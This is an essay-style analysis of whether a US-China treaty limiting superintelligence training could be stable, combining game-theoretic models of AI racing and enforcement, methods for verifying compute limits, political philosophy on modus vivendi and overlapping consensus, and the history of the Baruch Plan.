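The value of a decisive lead, W, depends on what the winner would do with it and on whether the winner's own AI would cause a catastrophe first. If p is the government's estimate of the chance of that catastrophe, G is the value of winning safely, and D is the loss if the catastrophe happens, then W = (1 − p)G − pD.

With G and D both at 200, W is 200 − 400p, which exceeds 106 when p is below about 0.235. A government that puts the danger at 20 percent will therefore cheat, while one that puts it at 25 percent will comply. Two governments with identical ideas of justice could differ by those five percentage points in their predictions of how a new AI system will behave.

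If G is 100, W is 100 − 300p. This can never exceed 100, so cheating is never worthwhile, even for a government that sees no danger. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what dominance is worth to Washington or Beijing. Moral disagreement affects the gain from winning. Some of that gain is material, such as profits and military safety, and the rest comes from deciding how the world will be run instead of leaving that to the rival. The closer the two governments' values are, the less either gains by being the one to decide.

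Moral disagreement also affects how much each side fears losing. Suppose a complying government thinks there is a 2 percent chance each round that its rival will secretly break out. If it expects to live tolerably under the victor, an outcome it values at 50, the treaty is worth about 59 to it. If it expects persecution or the end of its political system, which it values at −200, the treaty is worth about 17. That is less than the 20 it would get from an open race, if it believes racing would protect it. So a government with no wish to dominate anyone may abandon a treaty its rival is keeping.

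### Enmity and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, included this fear in a model of competing AI developers and called it enmity. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

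If nobody knows how skilled any team is, the teams settle on the safety level s at which none of them gains by changing its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

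Enmity measures how much each team minds losing to the other. With two teams and μ = 0.5, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance, and at 0.25 the teams take every precaution. The technology is the same in each case, so the difference in risk comes entirely from enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. A government that considered conquest by its rival worse than extinction would have an enmity above 1, and warnings about the dangers of AI would do little to restrain it.

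Enmity in the model is how badly each side expects to fare if the other wins, which is different from moral disagreement. Two kings may share a religion and a code of honour and still fight to the death over one throne. A state with alien values may frighten nobody if it leaves others alone. Shared moral standards are only one thing that could make losing bearable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A treaty that guaranteed the loser a share of AI's benefits would reduce enmity in this sense even if the two governments still despised each other's politics.

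Their other main result is that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's skill, which seems to count against a treaty that relies on inspection. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge of everyone's skill raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. But each team in this model chooses its level of safety only once. When parties can respond to one another's choices, they can also use information to decide how to respond.

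### When both sides fear the technology

If both governments believe that p is high, the game changes. Suppose cheating while the other state complies now brings only 5, because the cheating state's own AI endangers it, while mutual compliance still brings 6. Mutual racing brings 2, and complying alone brings 0. Each state now prefers to comply if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side only needs to be sure that the other will comply.

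This game may still end in a race. If a state thinks the other will comply with probability x, its expected payoff is 6x from complying and 5x + 2(1 − x) from cheating, so complying is better only when x is above two thirds. Inspection therefore helps here by reassuring honest states that the other will comply, whereas in the earlier game it mainly deterred cheating. If that reassurance works, the treaty can hold without threats.

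In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to map when states are in such a game. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it would be less bad, the states may be in an assurance game, which the paper calls "Trust". If it would be milder still, both race even though they know the race may ruin them. In another case, the leader pauses out of fear while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

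In their model, the race is most likely when the two sides are nearly equal, because a small sacrifice of safety can then decide the outcome. The small gap between American and Chinese models is therefore a reason to worry. Jaede's argument that equality helps to keep the peace could also be right, since it is about war rather than a race. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when it is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible.

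Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters from researchers and polls of the public, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These are evidence of what experts and voters think, but weaker evidence about the few officials in each capital who would decide whether to cheat.

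Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two companies that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading company's AI gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high, each does better by waiting for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and waiting are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes waiting easier to sustain, but racing can still be stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies could.

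The companies in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress for a while before releasing an AI model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down or speed up in response to what they learn.

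Some critics deny that AI competition between states is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. It argues that people who favour racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one country's race makes others more likely to race. This is persuasive to a government that takes the dangers seriously. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero will conclude little from it except that it should race more quietly to avoid provoking its rivals.

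### Power that shifts during the treaty

The political scientist James Fearon described another obstacle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. But if power is about to shift, the rising state can't commit to keeping the settlement once it is stronger, so the declining state may attack before that happens.

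Suppose two states share a benefit of 10 each round, which is worth 100 over the whole future when d is 0.9. If they fought a war, the winner would get everything, but each side would lose 10. The first state would win today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 50 to it. From the next round on, its chance of winning would be 0.2. The second state could then get 70 by fighting, so it would never accept a peace that left the first more than 30. Even if the first state took the whole benefit this round, peace would be worth at most 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 to it. It therefore attacks, although both states would have done better under a permanent split that gave the first 55 and the second 45.

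The two states in this example want the same thing and may agree about right and wrong. Their problem is that the stronger one would later have a reason to break its promise. AI makes this problem worse if a small lead can grow quickly. A treaty can help by slowing both sides' progress, but power may still shift in ways the treaty doesn't limit, for example if China learns to make the most advanced chips. The United States might then want to break the agreement before it loses its leverage, even if China had complied perfectly.

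A norm of promise-keeping would solve Fearon's problem if the declining state could rely on it. But that state would have to trust the norm when its rival had the most to gain by breaking it, and such trust is hard to justify when both sides have tested the norm only on smaller matters.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon pointed out that although patience (a high d) makes punishment more effective, as the condition for compliance shows, it also makes states bargain harder, because they expect to live with the terms for a long time. A treaty meant to last for decades could therefore be very hard to conclude, even if it would be fairly easy to keep.

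### Who pays for the punishment?

So far the injured state has carried out its threat automatically, but in practice a state that punishes a violator also loses something itself. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), studied treaties that protect things such as the ozone layer, where no higher authority can compel anyone. Punishing a violator is a public good: everyone benefits from it, whether or not they contributed. Suppose that the state imposing sanctions on Arland would lose 5, and that each of ten members, including that state, would gain 3 because the sanctions deter future cheats. The members together would gain 30 and lose only 5. But the state that acted alone would lose 2 overall, so each waits for another to act.

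The United States and China would each have to punish the other's breach themselves. But in a permanent race, the injured state would lose 4 per round, as would the cheat. Both would therefore be better off forgiving the breach and going back to complying, and a state that expects forgiveness isn't deterred from cheating. For this reason, Barrett requires that the injured parties would still want to carry out the threatened punishment when the time came.

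A penance would meet that requirement. The cheat could go back to complying while the injured state broke the limit for one round, so that the cheat got 0 and its victim got 10. The victim has no reason to skip the penance, because it gets 10 that round instead of the 6 it would get under the treaty. The cheat accepts because a round at 0 followed by the restored treaty is worth 54, while a permanent race is worth only 20. But this penalty is much milder than a permanent race. Leaving breakout aside, it deters cheating only if q is at least 0.74, compared with 0.11 when the penalty is a permanent race.

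A longer penance would deter more, and ten rounds would bring the required q back to about 0.11. But with AI, ten rounds would last five years, during which the injured state could train without limit while the violator paused. This would give the injured state a chance to break out, and no great power is likely to submit to such a punishment. Requiring the violator to hand over money or chips would be safer.

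In Barrett's models, self-enforcing environmental treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little more than they would have done anyway. When cooperation would achieve a lot, staying outside while others make the sacrifice is too tempting. A superintelligence treaty has an advantage if its members believe that any outsider's project could kill them all, because then no state can safely stay outside and leave the restraint to others. If they don't believe this, broad membership would be hard to achieve, going by Barrett's models.

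### What would raise the chance of catching a cheat?

Wagman (2026), who once chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible, and that a pact should aim to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is rational. She expects the U.S. and China to go on disagreeing about privacy, censorship and military use, but thinks they need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and which warning signs should make them slow down.

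The value of q depends on what China itself would conclude about an American violation, and vice versa, not on a formal ruling. The Council's veto therefore wouldn't stop an injured state from responding, but that state would have to be confident that a violation had occurred. If each side wrongly concluded in 2 percent of rounds that the other had cheated, and then raced for ever, the treaty would have only about a two-thirds chance of lasting ten years even if both sides complied. This assumes that each false alarm would affect both sides at once. Verification therefore has to confirm compliance as well as detect violations.

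*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, and sensors could measure the chips' electricity use. The other three methods are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and espionage. If each method had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have a 47 percent chance, close to the q of 0.5 in the breakout example. The combined chance would be lower if learning to defeat one method made the next easier to defeat.

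Governments could fairly soon use the three methods that rely on people, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the technical ones until research has made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that most methods needed years of work, but that giving inspectors access could often replace technology. Inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, whereas chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away. The commentary in AI Frontiers also relies on replacing technology with access. But a government that fears espionage may find it harder to grant such access than to accept a sealed device. Shih, Song and colleagues, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), still describe the available mechanisms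 as varying in maturity.

All of this works best in data centres that a state has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes how to gather raw evidence of what a cluster of chips has done, but leaves the search for undeclared chips to others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this search will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need less hardware.

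Newly made chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because inspectors could follow them from the few factories that make them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for most of the rest but still leave roughly a million missing.

Satellites can find most large sites. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four that were smaller. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who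 actively hides a site could keep 10,000 or even 100,000 chips secret, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

At 40 percent of full speed, 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Institute's draft in about a month. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about eight years, or ten months with 10,000 chips. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of catching a very large run and a poor chance of catching a small one, which is tolerable as long as small runs are harmless. Better algorithms steadily weaken that protection by letting a small hidden site do what once took a large one, which both lowers q and raises w. Training methods that spread one run over many small sites have a similar effect.

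A treaty could restrict research into such algorithms, but that research can require very little hardware. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some important ideas can be shown to work only in large experiments, which are easier to detect. Scher also speculates that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level.

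People working on a secret project might also report it, some because they thought it was wrong. If 200 engineers knew about a project, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it per round, the chance that at least one would do so in a given round is 87 percent. Scher would also offer informants asylum for their families and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. But as AI systems take over research, a project will need fewer engineers, and with 20 the chance falls to 18 percent. A government could reduce it further by choosing engineers who believed in the project.

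## Does a treaty that rests only on interest break down?

Two selfish states can keep a treaty as long as each would lose more if cooperation ended than it could gain by cheating. Those gains and losses change as one state grows stronger, so a treaty that suits both today may suit only one of them in ten years. The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that every agreement resting only on interest had this weakness. His main concern was how citizens with different faiths and philosophies can share a democracy, but his example of a fragile agreement is a treaty.

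### Two states at odds

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, calls an agreement that rests only on interest a modus vivendi. He says the phrase typically describes a treaty between two states with conflicting aims and interests. Prudent negotiators would look for terms that neither state could gain by breaking, and would make sure both states knew this. Each state would then comply out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each would stay ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and might do so if conditions changed.

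He argues against relying on such a treaty. Each state accepts the terms because it can't get better ones under the present balance of power. At some point the balance will change, and the state that has gained will demand new terms or break the old ones. Suppose the United States and China each agree to run no more than 100,000 frontier chips, because neither expects to outbuild the other. Ten years later, China can make far more chips than the United States and would probably win a race, so its reason for signing no longer holds.

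Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different worldviews support the same principles, each for moral reasons of their own. In his example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because his faith teaches toleration, and a follower of Kant or John Stuart Mill does so because she values autonomy or individuality. A third citizen has no complete philosophy but thinks fair cooperation normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. None of them would withdraw support if people who shared their outlook came to dominate the country, and Rawls treats this as the test of a real consensus. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed it because both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough.

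An AI treaty would pass the test if each government would keep to the limits even once it was confident of winning a race. An American official might refuse to race because they think no government may risk foreigners' lives without their consent. A Chinese official might refuse because they think the state has a duty to keep powerful technology under collective control. Both could refuse even if they disagreed about elections and free speech.

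However, a treaty that rests on fear of the technology might also survive a change in the balance of power. Rawls's argument assumes that a state gains more by breaking the agreement as it becomes stronger, but even the strongest state gains nothing from a system that kills its makers. A change in beliefs about the danger could still weaken such a treaty, as well as some moral objections to building the system. If Chinese researchers convinced their government that they could reliably control a superintelligent system, an objection to gambling with other people's lives might disappear along with the fear, but an objection to one country dominating all the others would remain.

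### From truce to principle

A modus vivendi can turn into something stronger, and Rawls thinks religious toleration did. After the Reformation, Christians accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. Over generations, many came to believe in it. The early truces were useful but insecure. The Peace of Augsburg, which in 1555 let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, held for about sixty years, until the Thirty Years' War began.

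Rawls explains the change partly by noting that few believers have worked out exactly what their religion implies about the constitution. They can come to value a tolerant government for the peace it brings, without deciding whether their faith requires, permits or forbids it. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their theology rather than give up toleration. Trust also grows, because people become more willing to do their part when they see others deliberately doing theirs. Rawls suggests that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time.

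Rawls also thinks institutions can encourage this process. They should settle the most divisive questions permanently, because a group that wants to keep basic rights open to bargaining shows that it is ready to revive the old conflict when its position improves. The public also needs shared rules for assessing evidence, and Rawls calls an agreement on justice worthless without them. Officials' reasoning should be simple enough for everyone to check. If they justify their decisions by elaborate calculations of total welfare, the people who lose will suspect them of cheating.

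Much of this advice suits an AI treaty. A limit on the number of operations is easier to check than a rule that allows training whenever the expected benefits exceed the risks. Agreed standards of evidence would help in a case like the warehouse in Nevada, where China had to interpret an American refusal. Settling the main question permanently is harder, because better algorithms force the parties to keep revising the limit. They could try to make the ban on superintelligence permanent and leave only the limit to a technical procedure, but a government could still reopen the bargain by disputing the limit.

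It is much less clear that the treaty would change what governments believe. Rawls describes a process that takes generations, among citizens who live under the same institutions and can watch one another comply. A few officials in Washington and Beijing would run the treaty, and either side could hide a violation. Rawls also assumes a shared tradition of democratic thought, from which citizens can draw common principles, and the two governments share no such tradition. Still, inspectors who worked in the other country's data centres for ten years would see a great deal of compliance, and some would later advise their governments.

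### What Rawls asks of peoples who are not liberal

In 1987 Rawls set relations between states aside, saying only that he accepted Kant's case against a world state and would look for principles to govern a confederation. He took up the subject in an essay, *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1993), which he expanded into a book with the same title in 1999. He imagines representatives who choose principles for international relations without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. Representatives of liberal democracies choose first. Representatives of "decent" peoples that are not liberal then face the same choice, and Rawls argues that they would accept the same principles. These include keeping treaties, fighting only in self-defence, not interfering in one another's affairs and respecting a short list of human rights.

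This thought experiment removes the influence of power by hiding who will have it. An American representative who didn't know whether America or China would lead in AI would have good reason to limit what the leader may do. Real negotiators know who is ahead, or think they do, so they need some other reason to accept the terms they would have chosen without knowing.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls requires a "decent" people to have no aggressive aims and to protect its members' lives, some freedom of conscience, personal property and freedom from slavery. Its judges and officials must sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. It must also consult the groups that make up society, allow them to dissent and give them a serious answer. It doesn't have to hold elections or treat all religions equally. These requirements fall well short of a shared moral outlook, but they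 are still a moral standard that a government could fail to meet.

People disagree about whether China's government meets Rawls's standard. Its defenders would point to its consultative bodies and its stated commitment to the common good, and its critics to its imprisonment of dissidents and the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Rawls didn't assume that democracies always behave well either, and he mentions that the United States helped to overturn elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. If either power fell short of the standard, then under his theory the other could have only a modus vivendi with it. His theory relies on suitable members for stability, much as Kant's league of republics does, but an AI treaty has to include whichever states can build the technology.

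Audard reports that some critics find these requirements too relaxed, because they tolerate serious limits on human rights, while others, including the British philosopher John Gray, think they impose a liberal idea of justice on the rest of the world. Foerster, in *Decent Peace Stability and Justice*, defends a more modest reading, in which Rawls is guiding liberal societies towards a "decent peace" and has no plan for a just liberal world order. An AI treaty could have a similarly modest aim, and might set even fewer requirements for how its members treat their own citizens.

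### Is peace reason enough?

Gray goes further and rejects the search for a moral consensus. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that there are many good ways to live, which reason can't rank and which give rise to different ideas of justice. But people who live in nearly any of these ways have an interest in peace, he says. "We do not need common values in order to live together in peace," he writes. He thinks people need common institutions where they can negotiate their conflicts.

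Fossen (2017), in *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract*, describes the idea behind this and similar theories as the priority of peace over justice. Defenders of these theories argue that peace is easier to achieve than a consensus on justice because it requires less of people, and that no one has to prove one view of justice correct to achieve it. They also warn that people who insist on perfect justice may destroy the peace they already have, though Fossen finds that these theorists have done little to show how likely this is. This danger seems greater between nuclear powers than within a settled democracy. For example, if Washington refused to limit superintelligence until China held free elections, the two countries would not agree on a limit.

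But most defenders of modus vivendi don't claim that self-interest alone is enough. John Horton, a British political theorist, says that parties can draw on moral, cultural and practical reasons as well as interest. Enzo Rossi's definition requires only that at least one party take part for reasons that are not moral or that don't fit a liberal idea of citizenship. These theories show how an agreement might work without a shared idea of justice, but they are weaker evidence that one could work without any moral motives, as the harshest version of the AI treaty would have to.

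Ferrara (2018), in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, doubts that an interest in peace explains much. Every country may want peace, but that doesn't explain why the United States should obey the same terms as San Marino, so Gray's explanation depends on a balance of power again. Ferrara also points out that if peace were all that mattered, a truce in Syria between the Assad regime, the Islamic State and al-Nusra would count as a modus vivendi. Gray avoids this by setting limits based on universal human values. Ferrara thinks this gives up Gray's original view, just as a pacifist who permits self-defence has adopted a theory of just war. This is a serious problem for a theory of good government, but it matters less to an AI treaty, whose parties can agree not to build something without approving of one another.

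Ferrara's own, more useful proposal is that some members can support an arrangement on principle while others support it out of prudence. Rawls usually writes as if a whole society moved from truce to principle together, but Ferrara finds such a mixture in *The Law of Peoples*, where well-ordered peoples deal with one another on principle and with other states partly from prudence. A middle power might support an AI treaty because it thinks racing is wrong, while the United States might support it because it fears losing the race. But the treaty would still be only as strong as the prudential support of the members most able to break it.

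Sala (2015), in *May Joint Commitment Stabilize Modus Vivendi?*, considers a source of loyalty other than shared justice or calculated advantage. People who divide the world into the saved and the damned may still live peacefully under liberal institutions, out of habit or for reasons within their own faith. Sala adds an idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argues that people commit themselves by doing something together. Two friends out walking may never have agreed to walk together, but if one turns back without a word, the other can fairly ask why. Horton replies that this kind of obligation is very weak. Years of joint inspections might make officials reluctant to end the arrangement without an explanation, but a government about to win the AI race could easily give one.

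### Self-restraint in a democracy and between states

In 2021 the political theorist Jacqueline Basu challenged Rawls's claim that shifts in power can undo an agreement resting on interest. She used models of democracy in which citizens obey the rules only because they expect to benefit. In these models, winners hold the next election and losers accept the result, even though power changes hands repeatedly.

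For example, suppose two parties each win half the elections. Governing is worth 10 a term and opposition is worth 4, and each term counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. A party that has just lost can expect 67 in total if it accepts the result. If a successful coup would bring it 100 and a failed one nothing, it will attempt a coup only if the chance of success is above 67 percent. The party can accept defeat without valuing democracy, but it has to expect a fair chance in later elections.

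Basu borrows four conditions for such a democracy from the political scientists Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast. The rules must limit what the government may do. Each citizen must expect to do better under the agreement than without it. Citizens must defend the agreement, including the parts that protect other people. They must also coordinate, so that each can count on the others to resist a violation. A president who cancels an election then faces resistance even from some of his own voters, who know they may need the same protection later. Basu calls this outlook equitable self-interest, a phrase she takes from Danielle Allen. People who hold it restrain themselves because they want the relationship to continue.

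Part of her conclusion follows from the definition. A self-enforcing democracy is one in which winners and losers both have enough reason to comply, so it survives an ordinary change of government. But the models also show what gives both sides reason to comply, which allows a comparison with a treaty between two or three states.

Clear rules carry over well to an AI treaty. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, both states know when one of them has exceeded it, provided they can measure it. Both may also expect to benefit, at least while they fear the technology or each other. But the losing party in the example accepts defeat because another election is coming. If the winner could cancel all later elections, the loser could expect only 40, and a coup with a 41 percent chance of success would be worth trying. A decisive lead in AI would be equivalent to cancelling all later elections, so a state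 that expects its rival to gain such a lead has less to lose by breaking the treaty first.

The condition that citizens defend one another's rights is even harder for a treaty to meet. In a democracy, one citizen can do little damage, and a would-be dictator needs thousands of people to cooperate. In a treaty between two states, either can end it alone, and no other member is there to defend the victim. A third member helps if it is strong enough to change the outcome. The Netherlands, for example, could in principle stop supplying chip-making machines to whichever power cheated. But two members can also combine against the third, and a country that depends on American protection may not punish the United States.

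People inside each state might help keep it to the treaty. Congress, American courts, engineers and voters could resist a president who broke it. China has no electorate that could remove its leaders, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. Domestic resistance would therefore restrain Washington more than Beijing, and American negotiators might see that as a reason not to sign.

Basu herself rejects the comparison between democracy and a treaty. A democratic agreement creates the offices that people compete for and regulates how they pass from one party to another, whereas states gain and lose power outside their treaties. Her reply to Rawls therefore does little to challenge his original example of a treaty. A treaty could become more like a democracy in this respect by bringing more of the relevant power under its rules, for example by putting all frontier chips in facilities that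 both countries control, but their armies and chip factories would still be outside those rules.

### The least that law needs

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a different view of how little agreement a legal system needs. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he starts from the fact that most people want to survive. People can easily hurt one another, no one is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long, their concern for others is limited, resources are scarce, and some are too shortsighted to follow rules that benefit them. Hart argues that, given these facts, any lasting society needs rules against violence, some form of property, a way to make binding promises, and sanctions. He calls this the minimum content of natural law.

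People may follow such rules from long-term interest, habit, concern for others or a wish to do as others do. Hart thinks sanctions needn't be the usual motive for obedience, because they also reassure those who would obey willingly that others won't exploit them. Rawls accepts that institutions which secure this minimum can encourage widespread loyalty, though he looks for a further loyalty based on justice. For a treaty, the minimum might be a ban on the most dangerous training, a duty to keep promises and some penalty for cheating. The parties could justify all three by their interest in survival, which suggests that they could share a minimal morality without sharing a worldview.

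Hart warns, however, that states lack the rough equality he found among individuals. Sanctions work within a country because those who keep the law can usually overpower those who break it. Among states, nobody can be sure of this, and punishing a great power may risk disaster. So he thinks it is reasonable that international law developed without central enforcement. He also thinks international law can exist even if states feel no moral obligation to obey it, since interest and habit may be enough.

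Hart thought states could live with such a weak system. Starting a war is dangerous even for the strongest state, because the result is hard to predict. States also can't attack one another in secret, the way a thief can rob a house, and other countries may join in. He therefore expected long periods of peace. His account gives good reason to expect states to follow many rules without a shared idea of justice. But like Beitz's examples of trade and diplomacy, it offers little reassurance about breakout, which a state could attempt in secret.

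### Agreeing on the rule and not on the reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how judges with opposed philosophies can agree on a verdict. One might protect a newspaper because free speech helps people find the truth, and another because the government can't be trusted to censor. If they tried to settle which reason was right, they might never decide the case. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement incompletely theorised. It differs from an overlapping consensus because the parties needn't share even a general principle of justice.

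The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in discussions leading up to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reported that people from opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The declaration is less encouraging as a precedent for a coercive treaty, because the Soviet Union and several of its allies abstained and the declaration created no body to enforce the rights it listed.

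A compute threshold suits this kind of agreement. The United States might accept a limit of 10²⁴ operations because it fears losing control of AI, and China because it fears an American lead. They can both obey the limit while disagreeing about its purpose. That disagreement becomes a problem when something happens that the drafters didn't foresee. If a new algorithm makes training ten times more efficient, a government worried about loss of control will want to lower the limit. A government that only wanted parity may see no need, since both sides have the same algorithm. The same problem arises with the company in Arland that split its training run into five, because whether five linked runs count as one depends partly on the rule's purpose.

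In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, to work with those worried about far more capable future systems. For example, both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, but for different reasons. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when action is urgent and the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon. Both conditions plausibly hold for the United States and China.

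But the stakes in their case are much lower. A researcher who abandons a joint campaign may weaken it, but gains no power over those who stay. Stix and Maas see these agreements as a stopgap. They warn that the agreements can be brittle, because the parties don't know where their agreement stops, and that vague wording may hide the lack of any real agreement. An AI treaty would need to add a procedure for deciding new cases, and the parties would have to accept its results even when they went against their own reasons for signing. That would again require a norm of promise-keeping or a strong enough interest in preserving the procedure.

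### Lasting and deserving to last

Rawls predicts that an agreement based on interest alone will be fragile. He also thinks that a society in which people support fair terms on principle is morally better than one in which they are waiting for a chance to break them. He later called his ideal "stability for the right reasons". Philosophers still argue about how much this kind of stability matters, and *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* (2026) examines whether it deserves the crucial importance he gave it.

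The prediction applies to the United States and China, though how long their treaty would last is unclear. An AI treaty might need to last only until people learn to build such systems safely, whereas a constitution should work for centuries. Sixty years of grudging compliance, like that under the Peace of Augsburg, could therefore be a success. But AI could shift power more in two years than a sixteenth-century prince could have in twenty, so a treaty based on interest has to slow those shifts as well as survive them.

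The moral judgement has less force between the United States and China. Rawls cares about citizens' reasons partly because a state coerces people who can't easily leave, so it owes them a justification they can accept. The United States and China would each negotiate their own terms, keep a veto and be able to resist, so neither could complain much that the other had signed for selfish reasons.

Arland's position is closer to a citizen's. The council of two could change the rules without Arland's consent, and leaving the treaty would do Arland serious harm. Justifying the rules by the balance of power would amount to telling Arland that it was weak. It might still comply while it needed imported chips. But as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, inspectors will depend more on local officials and engineers to report hidden sites. Those people have less reason to help if they regard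 the treaty as a bargain between two bullies.

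## How have earlier enforcement bodies fared among states with opposed values?

Since 1945, governments have created several international bodies to restrain wars, weapons and crimes, often with rivals whose politics they despised. The bodies differ in how much their members agree about right and wrong, and in what they can do to a member that breaks the rules. Comparing them gives some idea of whether force and shared standards can replace each other.

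### A judge without a veto

In June 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up in a speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. The existence of a dangerous plant run by anyone else would prove a violation.

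Baruch wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible, and he insisted that no state should be able to veto it. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months. This risk, known as breakout, left no time for long debates. His solution came closer to Hobbes's common judge than the US-China council does, but he didn't explain who would defeat a great power that resisted.

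The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946). Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". In December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Kihss (1946), who covered the vote for the New York Herald Tribune, Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

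The American and Soviet governments' interests explain much of the Baruch Plan's failure, although communism and capitalism were also opposed moral outlooks. Washington would surrender its bombs only after the controls were working, and Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would risk acting first, as Hobbes would have predicted. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister doubted an agreement was possible or even desirable.

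The opposed outlooks mattered more in choosing a judge. Most of the commission's members were friendly to the United States, so Moscow could expect to lose any dispute decided by majority vote. A state can accept a judge without sharing the judge's idea of justice, but it has to believe that the judge won't simply side with its rival. China might object to a fifteen-member AI council for the same reason.

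### Force with a veto

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise war. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can block it.

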